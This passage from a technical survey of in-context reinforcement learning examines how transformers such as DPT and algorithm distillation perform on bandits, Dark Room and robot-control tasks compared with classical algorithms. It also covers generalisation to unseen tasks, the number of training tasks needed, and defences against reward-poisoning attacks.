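A single layer of linear attention can carry out one update of either algorithm exactly. For SARSA, the input contains a stretch of recent experience and, in the last position, the current weights $w$. Each past step is stored as the features of its state and action, the features of the next state-action pair times $\gamma$, and the reward. The layer rearranges the last position into $(-w, w, 1)$, and the dot product of this vector with a past step is that step's TD error. The layer then sums the state-action features of the past steps, weighted by their TD errors, and uses the sum to compute the new $w$. The transformer supplies only the learning rule, and a separate program uses the new $w$ to choose actions, gathers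 more experience and runs the network again.

To train the network, Liang and Lai compute the correct SARSA update for each input and minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \hat w_{\text{network}} - w_{\text{SARSA}} \big\rVert^2.$$

Liang and Lai prove that if the network starts close enough to the right weights, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges to a correct solution and the loss falls exponentially. The correct solutions form a curve, because multiplying one weight matrix by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. The proof requires bounded features, rewards and weights. The training tasks must also be varied enough that the weights $w$, the features and the TD errors cover all directions, and errors in the two matrices must not cancel each other out. Liang and Lai checked these conditions by estimating the relevant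 constants for their own training tasks in simulation.

The training data in the experiments came from 5,000 random MDPs with nine states and four actions. The relevant blocks of weights started from small random values rather than values near the solution. After training, their cosine similarity to the constructed weights was 1.000 for both algorithms, so training converged even from starting values that the proof doesn't cover.

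On 100 new random MDPs, the networks' returns stayed close to those of the algorithms they had learned to imitate, over many updates. Both remained somewhat below the optimum because of the linear value estimates. These tasks require little foresight, since with $\gamma = 0.5$ a reward five steps away counts for only 3 percent of its value. But the same SARSA network also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task unlike its training tasks, matching true SARSA's result to two decimals. A network that has learned the exact update rule should transfer like this, because the rule does not depend on the training tasks.

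A two-head network with $\sigma$ attention matched the teacher, but a single $\sigma$ head and the softmax variants did not. A likely reason is that TD errors can be negative, but $\sigma$ outputs and softmax weights cannot. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by using attention weights only for similarity and storing the signed TD errors elsewhere. The actor-critic network's input also included a precomputed part of the actor's gradient. When Liang and Lai replaced this part with the raw features, the network no longer recovered the exact update.

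The training target is also much more informative than the labels in earlier sections. It includes every number in the teacher's new weights, whereas algorithm distillation provides only the teacher's actions and DPT provides only the best action in each task. A DPT would have to learn any internal estimates without being trained on them directly, and Liang and Lai's proof does not show that it would. The proof also does not cover learning to explore, because the separate program explores by taking a random action in a fixed fraction of steps.

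### One network for several domains

The cliff-walking result suggests that a learned rule can transfer if it depends on the training tasks only weakly. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, make this precise for policy evaluation. Their argument starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are. They use attention with an exponential in place of the softmax, which gives the kernel

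$$\kappa(x, y) = \exp\big(x^\top y/\omega\big),$$

where the temperature $\omega$ is a fixed setting. The network represents a value function as a weighted sum of similarities to the states $s_i$ in the context:

$$V(s) \approx \sum_i c_i\, \kappa(s_i, s).$$

The functions that such sums can form or approach make up a space called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. He and colleagues construct weights with which each layer performs one TD step in this space. The weights are the same for every trajectory, and all task-specific information comes from the context. One network can therefore serve two domains if their value functions both lie in the space and their state vectors have the same length, even if one task is to slide a plate and the other to lift an object over a wall. In Dark Room, such a network would have no built-in preference for the half of the room that contained the training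 goals.

The temperature $\omega$ determines how far experience in one state influences others. For two state vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, their similarity is 61 percent of a state's similarity to itself when $\omega = 1$, but only 0.7 percent when $\omega = 0.1$. A high temperature suits values that change gradually from state to state, and a low one suits values that change abruptly. He and colleagues conclude that one fixed kernel cannot serve tasks whose value functions lie in different spaces. This is somewhat too strict, because with enough context states this kernel can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region at any temperature. In practice, the approximation must be good enough with a short context and a limited number of layers.

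They tested the idea on five simulated robot-arm domains from the MetaWorld benchmark, each with 50 goal variations. The policies they evaluated were near-optimal with added noise. The attention weights came directly from the construction, and training adjusted only the scaling of each layer's update, in effect the TD step size. They trained on the noisiest policies and tested on less noisy ones, and the TD error fell in all five domains. A linear-attention network did poorly.

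Networks trained in one domain also worked across four of the domains (Pick-Place, Pick-Place-Wall, Shelf-Place and Plate-Slide) but failed on Button-Press. This fits the theory, since the same temperature worked for those four domains and Button-Press needed a very different one.

The test is limited, however, because He and colleagues measured TD errors only for states early in an episode, as the values jump too abruptly elsewhere. A low TD error on selected states does not guarantee accurate values. The construction also adds a constant to every estimate. The paper states that this constant cancels in the TD error, but a fraction $1-\gamma$ of it remains because the next state's value is multiplied by $\gamma$. In an artificial two-dimensional task designed so that its value function lies in the right space, the average error was 0.00034 after correcting for the constant.

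The robot-arm tests used attention weights taken from the construction, not learned through training. The tests therefore show that one set of weights can work in several domains, but they don't show that training on one domain would find it.

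## Controlled experiments on new tasks of the trained kind

The most direct way to find out what training produces is to run the network, with its weights frozen, on new tasks drawn from the training distribution. A five-armed bandit has five mean rewards drawn from a continuous range, so the test bandits are typical of the training bandits but never identical to them. Under all three accounts of what the network has learned, it should do well on such tasks, so the results mainly show how well it performs. How impressive that performance is depends on which algorithms it is compared with and what information they are given in advance.

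### Five arms

Lee and colleagues tested their five-armed DPT on 200 new bandits. In the offline test, the model received a record of pulls like those in training and had to choose one arm. It chose better than two simple rules and about as well as Thompson sampling. One rule picks the arm with the highest average payout, so it can pick a poor arm that happened to pay well on its only pull. The other, the lower confidence bound (LCB), avoids arms with few pulls. That helps when the pulls in the record favour good arms, but here the favoured arm was random.

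Online, DPT's regret over 500 pulls matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. These were strong opponents. Lee and colleagues gave Thompson sampling the correct noise level and a normal prior with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, the same as for the uniform distribution that generated the arms' means. The prior is slightly wrong, because 8 percent of it lies outside the range from 0 to 1. For UCB they tried several exploration bonuses and kept the best one, so that it pulls the arm with the highest value of

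$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{1/n_a},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average payout so far and $n_a$ the number of pulls. So DPT equalled a Thompson sampler that had almost the right prior, but did not beat it.

### Ten arms with hidden features

Lee and colleagues' second test was a linear bandit with ten arms, two features per arm and new weights in each task. The training contexts came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignores the features. On 200 new tasks of 200 pulls each, DPT did nearly as well as LinUCB, which was given the features, and much better than that version of Thompson sampling.

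DPT learned how the arms are related from the labels of its training records. But the ten arms kept the same features throughout training and testing, so the network had to learn only one set of relations, and the experiment does not show that it could infer a new set during a task. LinUCB is also not the strictest possible baseline, since it is given the features but not the distribution of the weights, which DPT could learn from its training tasks.

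### Prices and stock orders

Wang, Pan and colleagues compared a 12-layer transformer with specialised algorithms on four kinds of problem. Each test lasted 100 rounds, and they averaged the regret over 100 runs.

| Problem | What the player does not know | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with 20 arms | the arms' means, which follow a standard normal distribution | UCB, Thompson sampling |
| Linear bandit in the plane | the direction of the best action | LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling |
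| Pricing | how demand depends on the price and six market features | two regression methods, Thompson sampling |
| Stock ordering | how demand depends on four features, and how noisy it is | quantile regression, online gradient descent |

The transformer had lower regret than every algorithm it was compared with on all four problems. In pricing, its advantage over the best of them grew as the number of market features rose from 4 to 10 to 20, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. A transformer also did better than an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, after the same training.

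Wang, Pan and colleagues trained another transformer on products whose demand followed one of two formulas, one linear and one with a squared term. The algorithms it was compared with all assume linear demand, which puts them at a disadvantage on a mixture of the two. But the transformer also outperformed them when every test product had linear demand, so their wrong assumption cannot fully explain its advantage.

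The paper gives two reasons why the transformer outperforms the algorithms it was compared with. Training has fitted the transformer to the task distribution, whereas the other algorithms start without any information about it. The transformer also acts more greedily, and the others were designed for long runs, in which early exploration has time to improve later results.

The size of the effect can be estimated for the 20-armed bandit. The best of 20 standard normal means is 1.87 on average. UCB begins by pulling every arm once, which takes a fifth of the game and adds about 37 to the expected regret. A player who knows the prior can stop looking sooner. If an arm gives a reward of 1.9 on its first pull, this player estimates its mean at 1.58, and any given untried arm has a 6 percent chance of being better. In pricing, the allowed prices run from 0 to 30, but the best price for a typical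 product is about 0.9. A pretrained network can start near that price, while a regression method has no basis for doing so without data.

The opponents' settings probably widened the gap. In the paper's version of Thompson sampling, the variance of the draw for an arm with $n_a$ pulls is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\log T}}{n_a} \approx \frac{3.03}{n_a} \quad\text{for } T = 100.$$

(The printed denominator is $\min\{1, n_a\}$, which would keep the variance from ever shrinking, so $\max\{1, n_a\}$ was presumably intended.) The payout noise has a variance of 0.2, so the variance of an arm's estimated mean is about $0.2/n_a$, 15 times smaller than the variance this version uses. If a player has pulled each of two arms ten times and their averages differ by 0.5, Thompson sampling with the correct variance would pull the apparently worse arm less than 1 percent of the time, but this version would pull it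 26 percent of the time. The linear version inflates the variance by the same factor. The extra randomness helps in proving worst-case guarantees, but it wastes many pulls on worse arms in a game of 100 rounds.

This may largely explain why the transformer beat Thompson sampling here but only matched it in Lee and colleagues' test, where the sampler had the right noise level and nearly the right prior. The two studies also differed in the number of arms and the length of the game, so comparing them is not enough to confirm this explanation.

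### Opponents with the same prior

A fairer test gives the transformer and the algorithms it is compared with the same prior. Wang, Pan and colleagues did this by drawing the training and test tasks from the same small pool. The exact posterior is then one probability for each task in the pool. With pools of 4 and 100 tasks, the transformer and the Bayesian methods that used this posterior all clearly beat the classical algorithms. Any algorithm that has the prior can therefore get a large part of the transformer's advantage.

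The transformer still had lower regret than posterior sampling in one setting, 20-armed bandits with four possible tasks, mainly because it chose better arms in the first few rounds. Wang, Pan and colleagues conclude that it had learned a new decision rule that is greedier than posterior sampling.

These tasks strongly favour greedy choices, however. An arm's mean reward differs by 1.1 on average from one of the four tasks to another, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so almost any pull reveals a lot about which task the model is in. Choosing the arm with the highest expected reward therefore sacrifices little information, while posterior sampling gives up reward for unneeded exploration. The training loss favours posterior sampling, so the lower regret comes from departing from the training target, and the same departure might increase regret on a harder task. The comparison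 may also be slightly inaccurate, because the printed formula for the posterior lacks the factor of 2 in the normal density, which is equivalent to counting every reward twice. If the code has the same error, the model was compared with an overconfident version of posterior sampling.

*Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison. The task is to find the best input of an unknown function by trying one input after another. The functions come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions for which exact Bayesian updating is possible. One version of Thompson sampling uses the exact posterior, and the other draws its samples from a transformer trained on functions from the same prior. The exact version had slightly lower regret, but the difference was small compared with the gap to random search, even when the inputs had 16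 dimensions. The paper attributes the difference to approximation error. This error can matter when the algorithm gathers data for which the network has not fully learned the posterior, which is another case of the mismatch between training histories and the model's own histories.

Chen and colleagues likewise found that DPT, with Lee and colleagues' default settings, differed from Thompson sampling on bandits with normally distributed noise, in both regret and action probabilities.

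Other methods that use the prior can outperform Thompson sampling. The Gittins index, which plans ahead, did so in Duan and colleagues' five-armed bandits, but none of the comparisons above tests DPT against a method of this kind.

Even simple rules improve a great deal with prior knowledge. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) gave greedy rules a prior that ranks the individual arms correctly. With 2,000 arms and 50,000 pulls, always pulling the arm with the best estimate had a regret of 156 with the prior and about 2,000 without it. A variant that adds some randomness had a regret of 77, compared with 908 for Thompson sampling. But with only 20 arms and a noisy ranking, the same variant had a regret of 588, compared with 123 for Thompson sampling, so greedy rules are much riskier with few arms and an unreliable prior. DPT could not learn such a ranking from Lee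 and colleagues' five-armed bandits, because every arm in them has the same prior.

On this evidence, the transformer has little advantage over classical bandit algorithms once they are given the same prior and sensible settings. Exact methods tie with the transformer or do slightly better, except where exploration is hardly needed. The transformer's practical benefit is that nobody has to write down the prior or derive the update. This matters little for five independent arms, where Thompson sampling takes a few lines of code, but more for tasks whose posterior is hard to compute.

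### Held-out goals in Dark Room

Lee and colleagues' main test beyond bandits used the 20 Dark Room goals they had left out of training. An agent that knows the goal scores about 92 in a 100-step episode, because the walk from the starting corner takes nine steps on average.

In the offline test, DPT received 100 different contexts. When the context recorded an expert's play, DPT's return was close to the optimum. When it recorded random play, which averaged a return of 1.1, DPT averaged 61.5. If the context included a step onto the goal, DPT walked straight there. If it always did so and earned nothing otherwise, an average of 61.5 would mean that about two thirds of the contexts showed the goal. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from contexts that did not show where the goal was.

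Algorithm distillation (AD) also did well when given a record of expert play, but it did worse than DPT when given a record of random play, because it learns only to play somewhat better than the record it is given.

Online, with 20 trials of up to 40 episodes, DPT found the goals faster than AD and ended with a higher return than RL². PPO, which learned each task from scratch, made no real progress. These comparisons are uneven:

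- **PPO** had 4,000 steps per task. With the same settings, it needs about 100,000.
- **RL²** trained for a stay of four episodes, and its reported score comes after those four. DPT's final score comes after 40.
- **AD** had a context of 100 steps, a single episode instead of the two to four that Laskin and colleagues found it needs. DPT's context was equally short, but one visit to the goal tells it everything it needs.

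DPT still outperformed AD in the fairer comparison, where both trained on the same PPO data, but AD's context was as short as before.

A stronger baseline than any of these would be a simple hand-written program that sweeps the room row by row, which takes 99 steps, and stops when it receives a reward. It would earn about 50 in the first episode and the full 92 in every later one. The program relies on knowing that the room has one fixed goal, which DPT can also learn from its training tasks. DPT cannot match the program in the first episode, which it plays with an empty context.

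DPT's returns on held-out goals were close to its returns on training goals. This rules out the narrowest version of the recognition account, in which the network stores the 80 training goals and selects one. It also rules out exact posterior sampling over those 80 goals, which would assign zero probability to every held-out goal. The network must have learned a rule that extends beyond the training goals, such as returning to the square that gave a reward.

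But Lee and colleagues chose the held-out goals at random from the whole room, so a held-out square away from the walls had a 99.9 percent chance of being right next to a training goal. Interpolating between neighbouring goals would be enough to reach it. The same 20 goals served as the validation set, so any settings chosen using validation results could have favoured them slightly.

The amount of data mattered more than the size of the network. Performance was worse with 10,000 training records than with 100,000, but hardly changed with the number of layers or the length of the vectors.

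### Miniworld

In Miniworld, the agent stands in a square room with a box of a different colour in each corner, and only one colour brings a reward. The agent sees 25 by 25 pixel colour images. DPT learned to find the right box offline from both random and expert records, and it learned faster online than AD and RL².

The Miniworld test shows that the method works with images, but there are only four tasks, one for each colour, and all four occur in training. Once the agent knows which colour is rewarded, it only has to repeat behaviour it has practised. Because Miniworld only requires the agent to recognise a familiar task, success there supports the recognition account as well as any other.

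### DPT against newer methods

Researchers now commonly split Dark Room's goals into 80 for training and 20 for testing, as Dong and colleagues did for their Decision Importance Transformer. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on the same split. The model scored about 87 on the held-out goals, where optimal play scores about 92. But its prompts contained examples of optimal play for the goal it had to find, so the score is comparable to DPT's near-optimal result when given an expert's record and does not measure exploration.

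*Heuristic Transformer* (Dippel, Peng and Lisitsa, 2026) adds an extra input to DPT. A separate network is first trained to compress past transitions into a few numbers that represent a belief about the task's rewards. The transformer then takes this belief as input along with the context and the query state, and trains on optimal actions as DPT does. In Dark Room, it found goals faster than DPT and collected more reward in the early episodes. Its lead was larger in a harder version of the room, where DPT often failed to find the goal, and persisted when the agent's moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. It also learned faster than DPT in Miniworld.

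The belief is computed from past transitions, so it adds no evidence that a full record lacks. If DPT already extracted all the relevant information from its context, as an exact posterior sampler would, a summary of the same record could not improve its decisions. The improvement suggests that DPT, as trained in practice, misses some of this information, although differences in network size or training could also contribute.

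Dippel and colleagues also tested four simulated robots. On a walking robot, the best version of their model scored 3,565 ± 433 and DPT scored 3,099 ± 433, so the intervals overlap considerably. On a running robot, the scores were 1,968 ± 61 and 1,879 ± 61. These tests also provide little evidence about adapting to new tasks because, as they note, each robot's task is essentially fixed. They treat RL² as a "soft upper bound" because it can interact with the tasks during training, although it had finished below DPT in Lee and colleagues' Dark Room test.

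DPT does not always beat AD. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared them in Minigrid, a set of grid worlds, on four kinds of task that both had trained on. AD succeeded in every run.

| Task | AD | DPT |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing lava, 2 barriers | 100% | 85% |
| Crossing lava, 3 barriers | 100% | 75% |
| Crossing walls, 3 barriers | 100% | 5% |
| Crossing walls, 5 barriers, larger grid | 100% | 0% |

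The paper attributes DPT's failures to tasks that require more structured sequences of actions. This explanation fits the results poorly, because DPT did far better with lava, which ends the episode, than with walls, which only block the agent. A problem with the training data or labels for the wall tasks seems at least as likely. The comparison comes from an appendix, and all the rates are multiples of 5 percent, which would be consistent with only 20 runs per task. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that Lee and colleagues' ranking of the two methods holds generally.

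### Longer records and continuous control

AD's main practical problem is the length of its context. Attention compares every position with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the length. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, replaced the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent network whose computation grows in proportion to the length. They trained both models on the learning histories of ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms in four families of tasks, in which a robot has to reach an unknown point, push an object to an unknown place, run at an unknown speed, or run in an unknown direction. They trained each model three times and tested it on ten unseen tasks per family.

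Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size in all four families. Its lead was small for reaching and for running at a set speed, and larger for pushing and for running in a set direction, where the transformer had the worst result of all the methods. The best context length varied by family. For running at a set speed, only a context that held the whole thinned-out learning history produced real improvement, while a shorter one worked better for reaching.

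Beaussant and Mounsif also compared AD with two methods that, unlike AD, update their weights on the test task. AD with Mamba beat MACAW, which trains on fixed data, in all four task families. It beat MQL, which interacts with its training tasks, in two of them. MACAW's original tests used 45 training tasks, but here it had only 15 in the speed family and 30 in the direction family. AD's curves show only the context length that worked best, which favours it somewhat. Except in the reaching tasks, AD fell well short of the algorithms whose histories it had learned from.

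Unseen tasks in these families can be very close to the training tasks. With 30 random training directions, a new direction is on average only 6 degrees from the nearest one. A robot that recognised the nearest training direction and ran exactly that way would lose about 1 percent of its speed in the right direction. Near-perfect performance on such a test could therefore come from recognition alone.

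## Controlled experiments on tasks unlike those in training

Researchers use "generalisation" to describe success on two kinds of new task. Some lie among the training tasks, like the Dark Room goals that Lee and colleagues left out of training. Others change something that all the training tasks had in common, as when a bandit has twice the usual noise, a room's controls have swapped functions, or someone falsifies a slot machine's payouts.

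### When the true task has little or no prior probability

Exact Bayesian learning can fail badly on such tasks. In one example, a player chooses between two arms. Arm A gives a reward with probability 0.6 in every task. Arm B gives a reward with probability 0.2 in half of the training tasks and 0.5 in the other half, so A is the better choice in every training task. In the test task, B gives a reward with probability 0.8.

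Bayes' rule can only move probability between tasks that have nonzero prior probability. If the player receives a record of 100 pulls of B with 80 payouts, a payout rate of 0.5 fits the record much better than 0.2, so the posterior concentrates on 0.5. The player then chooses A and loses 0.2 per round. A longer record of this kind would make the player more confident in the wrong rate.

Now suppose that B pays with probability 0.8 in one training task in a million. Each payout from B multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.5 by 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4. About 70 pulls of B in offline data are then enough, on average, to make 0.8 the likelier value. But a Thompson sampler that gathers its own data online hardly ever collects that evidence, because it pulls B only when it draws the one task in which B is better, which happens about once in a million rounds.

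A broader prior avoids both failures. A player who initially treats every payout probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely would estimate B's payout probability at 81/102, or 0.79, from the same 100 pulls.

Theoretical guarantees hold only when the training tasks cover the test tasks, a condition that enters Lee and colleagues' regret bound through the factor $C$. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma and Wang, 2025) proves a related result for prediction problems. A transformer trained on a mixture of easy and hard tasks learns at the best possible rate for every test distribution within a fixed chi-squared divergence of the training distribution. This divergence is 9 if training draws tasks uniformly and testing draws uniformly from a tenth of them. Like $C$, it is infinite if the test task had zero probability in training.

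A trained network does not necessarily fail where the exact Bayesian does. A training set of 100,000 records would probably not include the one-in-a-million task. In that case, the training loss does not determine whether the network acts like a learner with the narrow prior or one with the broad prior, so this has to be tested by experiment.

### Other noise levels, other rewards and longer runs

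Lee and colleagues also tested their five-armed DPT on bandits with noise levels absent from its training. It remained about as robust as Thompson sampling, both offline and online. It still performed well when they replaced the normally distributed payouts with Bernoulli payouts, which are either 0 or 1.

The Bernoulli test is a smaller change from training than it sounds. An arm that pays 1 with probability 0.9 has a standard deviation of 0.3, as in training, and no Bernoulli arm can have a standard deviation above 0.5. Payouts of 0 and 1 were also common in training, where the means ran from 0 to 1. The average payout of an arm still estimates its mean, whatever the shape of the noise. A network that tracks averages and pull counts will be overconfident when the noise increases, but its estimates will still approach the right values for the arms it keeps pulling.

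Wang, Pan and colleagues ran a similar test on their pricing problem. They trained the transformer with a noise variance of 0.2 and tested it with variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. It had lower regret than the specialised algorithms in all three cases. These changes are small, since the standard deviation goes from 0.45 to 0.32 or 0.55. They also trained on two types of demand and tested on a single type. This shift is modest too, because it only doubles the probability of each task that remains, so $C$ is 2.

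In the stock-ordering problem, the paper extended the test from 100 rounds to 200. The transformer's orders stayed close to the best ones after round 100, even when ordering too little hid information because the seller saw only sales and not unmet demand. However, the network read only a fixed number of recent rounds in both training and testing, so it never had to process a longer input than it was trained on. The result supports using a sliding window in long runs of an unchanging task, but it is not evidence that a transformer can handle longer contexts than those in training.

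### New controls and a joined route

Lee and colleagues tested DPT on a version of Dark Room where the goal stays in one corner but the effects of the five actions are shuffled between tasks. The action that moves the agent up in one task may move it left or leave it in place in another. The test used 20 of the 120 possible assignments of effects to actions, none of them seen in training. Given a record of 100 steps, DPT found the optimal policy every time and earned the maximum return of 83. Online, once it had identified the assignment, it played almost perfectly from the next episode on.

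This result rules out a network that only stores whole assignments and picks the nearest one, because a nearly correct assignment can still send the agent the wrong way. But every part of a new assignment had probably appeared in training. If training covered the other 100 assignments, each action had each of the five effects in at least four of them. The network only had to infer the effects one at a time and then use the actions that lead to a familiar goal. In 100 random steps, each action came up about 20 times.

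Another test used three possible tasks in a dark room. DPT was trained only on expert demonstrations of two of them. At test time, its context again contained demonstrations of those two, but it had to solve the third. DPT combined parts of the two demonstrated routes into a path to the third goal. A Bayesian learner with only the two training tasks in its prior would give the third task zero probability, so the network must have generalised in some other way. However, Lee and colleagues show only one layout and path, which is too little evidence that DPT can join routes in general.

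### Training data that favour the right answer

A DPT trained on contexts from an informed player can treat its own pulls as expert advice. *In-Context Curiosity* tested how much this matters when the test tasks also become noisier. The experiments used three-armed bandits and two kinds of training data. In the "ideal" data, the policy that generated the contexts pulled the best arm with probability 0.2 and otherwise chose arms according to randomly drawn frequencies. In the "tricky" data, that probability was 0.8.

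The size of the bias follows from these numbers if the policy draws new frequencies at each step, as the paper's notation suggests. In the tricky data, the best arm gets 87 percent of the pulls and each of the others gets 7 percent. A network that treats its own pull as the expert's would therefore multiply the odds that the pulled arm is the best by 13 before seeing the payout. In the ideal data the factor is 1.75, so these data also produce some bias.

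The paper's remedy adds a second network that predicts each arm's mean payout, $\hat\mu_a$, from the context. The decision network receives these predictions as input and trains on the loss

$$-\log M_\theta(a^* \mid D) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a (\hat\mu_a - \mu_a)^2\, M_\theta(a \mid D).$$

The second term rewards it for giving probability to arms whose means the predictor gets wrong. An argument from averages, like the one for DPT's ordinary loss, gives the ideal output. If $p_a$ is the posterior probability that arm $a$ is best and $v_a$ the predictor's average squared error on that arm for a given context, then

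$$M(a \mid D) = \frac{p_a}{\nu - \lambda v_a},$$

where $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a perfect predictor, $v_a$ is the posterior variance of the arm's mean, so the term acts as a bonus for uncertainty, rather like the one in UCB.

Suppose the posterior probabilities are 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, the first arm's mean is known exactly, and the other two means each have a posterior variance of 0.01. With $\lambda = 100$, the probability of each uncertain arm rises from 0.1 percent to 2.2 percent, which is enough to keep testing them. The bonus disappears as their means become known.

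DPT's regret rose more steeply with test noise than that of the model with the bonus. The difference was small after training on the ideal data and larger after training on the tricky data, but in very noisy tests the two models had similar regret. One reason the bonus helps only partly may be that the predictor learns from the same biased records as the decision network and can be overconfident in the same way.

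The two kinds of data also differ in more than the expert's pulls. The tricky data had longer episodes and a fixed noise variance of 0.1, while the variance in the ideal data ranged from 0.1 to 1. When the test variance was 0.9, a model trained on the tricky data would treat each payout as nine times as informative as it was. Some of the damage may therefore come from the low noise in training rather than from the expert's pulls. Varying the noise and the pulls separately would show how much each contributes.

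### Corrupted rewards

A test task can also contain false data. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025), an attacker alters the rewards in Lee and colleagues' five-armed bandits. With probability 0.4, the player sees the true reward plus an offset the attacker chose for that arm. The attacker learns offsets that make the player earn as little reward as possible, with a penalty if the offsets become too large.

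For example, an offset of −2 on an arm with a mean of 0.9 lowers its average observed payout to 0.1. More pulls do not help, because the average converges to the wrong value.

To defend against this, Sasnauskas and colleagues train DPT and a set of attackers together. The model plays 200 tasks, each with its own attacker, and then trains on the corrupted records with the true best arm as the label. The attackers train on the results too, and the cycle repeats 20 times. The table gives the regret over 500 pulls, which would be about 167 for random choice. In the last column, each method faces attackers trained against it.

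| Method | True payouts | Random offsets | Trained attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| DPT with adversarial training | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

Ordinary DPT performed badly under attack, though better than Thompson sampling and UCB. On bandits with linear structure, however, its regret under attack was 71, about twice that of LinUCB. Adversarial training cut that regret to 2.5.

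Adversarial training did not help against random offsets, however. The adversarially trained model did better against attackers designed to hurt it than against these offsets. This is probably because a trained attacker does the most damage by making the best arm look bad, so a model that has seen many such attackers can learn to treat strange payouts as evidence that an arm is the best one. Random offsets carry no information about which arm is best. Sasnauskas and colleagues describe the model as a posterior sampler whose posterior takes the corruption into account, which fits the results as long as the corruption in the test resembles the corruption in training.

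Results with a more flexible attacker support the same reading. This attacker is itself a transformer and adjusts the false payouts to what the player has done so far. The model trained on fixed offsets had a regret of 88 against it, hardly better than ordinary DPT at 98. A model trained against such adaptive attackers had a regret of only 37, but its regret on true payouts rose to 21.

In a 5 by 5 Dark Room with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other, the trade-off was similar. With true rewards, ordinary DPT scored 307 and the adversarially trained version scored 267. Under an attack aimed at ordinary DPT, they scored 144 and 268, respectively.

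### Tasks that change midway

All the models so far rely on the task staying the same while the context grows. Run and Ding survey what happens when the task changes. Rewards may switch, the effects of actions may drift, or an old situation may return. A record of past play can then mislead the agent, though it may become useful again later.

Suppose arm A has a mean reward of 0.9 for 100 pulls and then drops to 0.3, while arm B stays at 0.5. A player who averages all of A's rewards needs another 200 pulls before the average falls to 0.5, and loses 40 in reward compared with switching to B immediately. A player who averages only A's last 20 rewards needs 14 pulls and loses 2.8. But a short window makes every estimate noisier, and if it covers the last 20 rounds rather than each arm's last 20 rewards, it soon contains no pulls of B.

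Lee and colleagues' bandit model could not learn to weight recent payouts more heavily than old ones, because it has no position codes and was trained on shuffled contexts. One could simulate tasks that change, keep the records in order, and use the currently best arm as the label. The ideal output would then be the posterior probability that each arm is best now, accounting for the chance of an unnoticed change. As with corrupted rewards, this training would protect only against the kinds of change that the simulator produces.

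Tests on held-out goals do not measure this ability. Run and Ding recommend measuring how quickly performance recovers after a shift and how strongly outdated context affects it. They note that the field has no common standard for such tests yet.

### How many training tasks it takes

In the tests above, researchers changed the test task and kept the training set fixed. The clearest evidence on when a network generalizes beyond its training tasks comes from varying the training set and keeping the test tasks fixed, in an experiment on a prediction problem. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. A task is a vector $w$ of eight numbers. The network reads up to 16 examples, each with an input $x$ and a target $y = w^\top x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2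 = 0.25$, and predicts each target from the examples before it.

Every training sequence used one of $M$ fixed vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, which Raventós and colleagues had drawn from a normal distribution. They then tested the network on new vectors from the same distribution. This allows a comparison with two exact Bayesian solutions. If the prior contains only the $M$ training vectors, the best estimate is

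$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e_i}, \qquad e_i = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

an average of the training vectors, weighted by how well each explains the examples. If the prior is the whole normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$.

Suppose each task is defined by one number, its slope, instead of eight. The training tasks have slopes −1 and 1, and the true slope is 3. After one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 3$, the first estimate is 1.00, and it never exceeds 1. The ridge estimate is 2.4 after one such example and 2.82 after four.

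With up to about 64 training vectors, the trained network behaved like the memorising solution and was close to optimal on the training tasks but poor on new ones. With more vectors, it did better than that solution on new tasks. At around $2^{15}$ (33,000) vectors, it matched ridge regression, even on vectors halfway between pairs of training vectors, where the memorising solution failed.

The effect of longer training reversed between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Below this threshold, more sequences per task moved the network towards the memorised list, at least from about 1,000 tasks upwards. Above it, they moved the network towards ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. The general solution therefore depends on the network not fitting its training distribution perfectly. This is a problem for DPT because Lee and colleagues' theorem assumes a perfect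 fit, and a network that perfectly fitted a short list of training tasks would fail on new ones.

Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network had simply stored the training vectors imprecisely. They replaced each vector in the first solution's prior with a small spread of nearby vectors and chose the size of the spread to work best on new tasks. The transformer still did better on those tasks than this modified solution.

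The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about $2^{14}$ at 8 dimensions to $2^{16}$ at 32. This is slower than the growth in the number of vectors needed to cover the space, which is exponential. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Small networks had a lower threshold than large ones.

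### Whether the general solution lasts

In later work too, training on too few tasks leads to memorising. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) mathematically derives a similar transition that depends on the number of tasks per dimension. In the ten-dimensional setting of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss falls steadily with either 10 or 100 tasks, but the test loss falls with 100 tasks and rises with 10.

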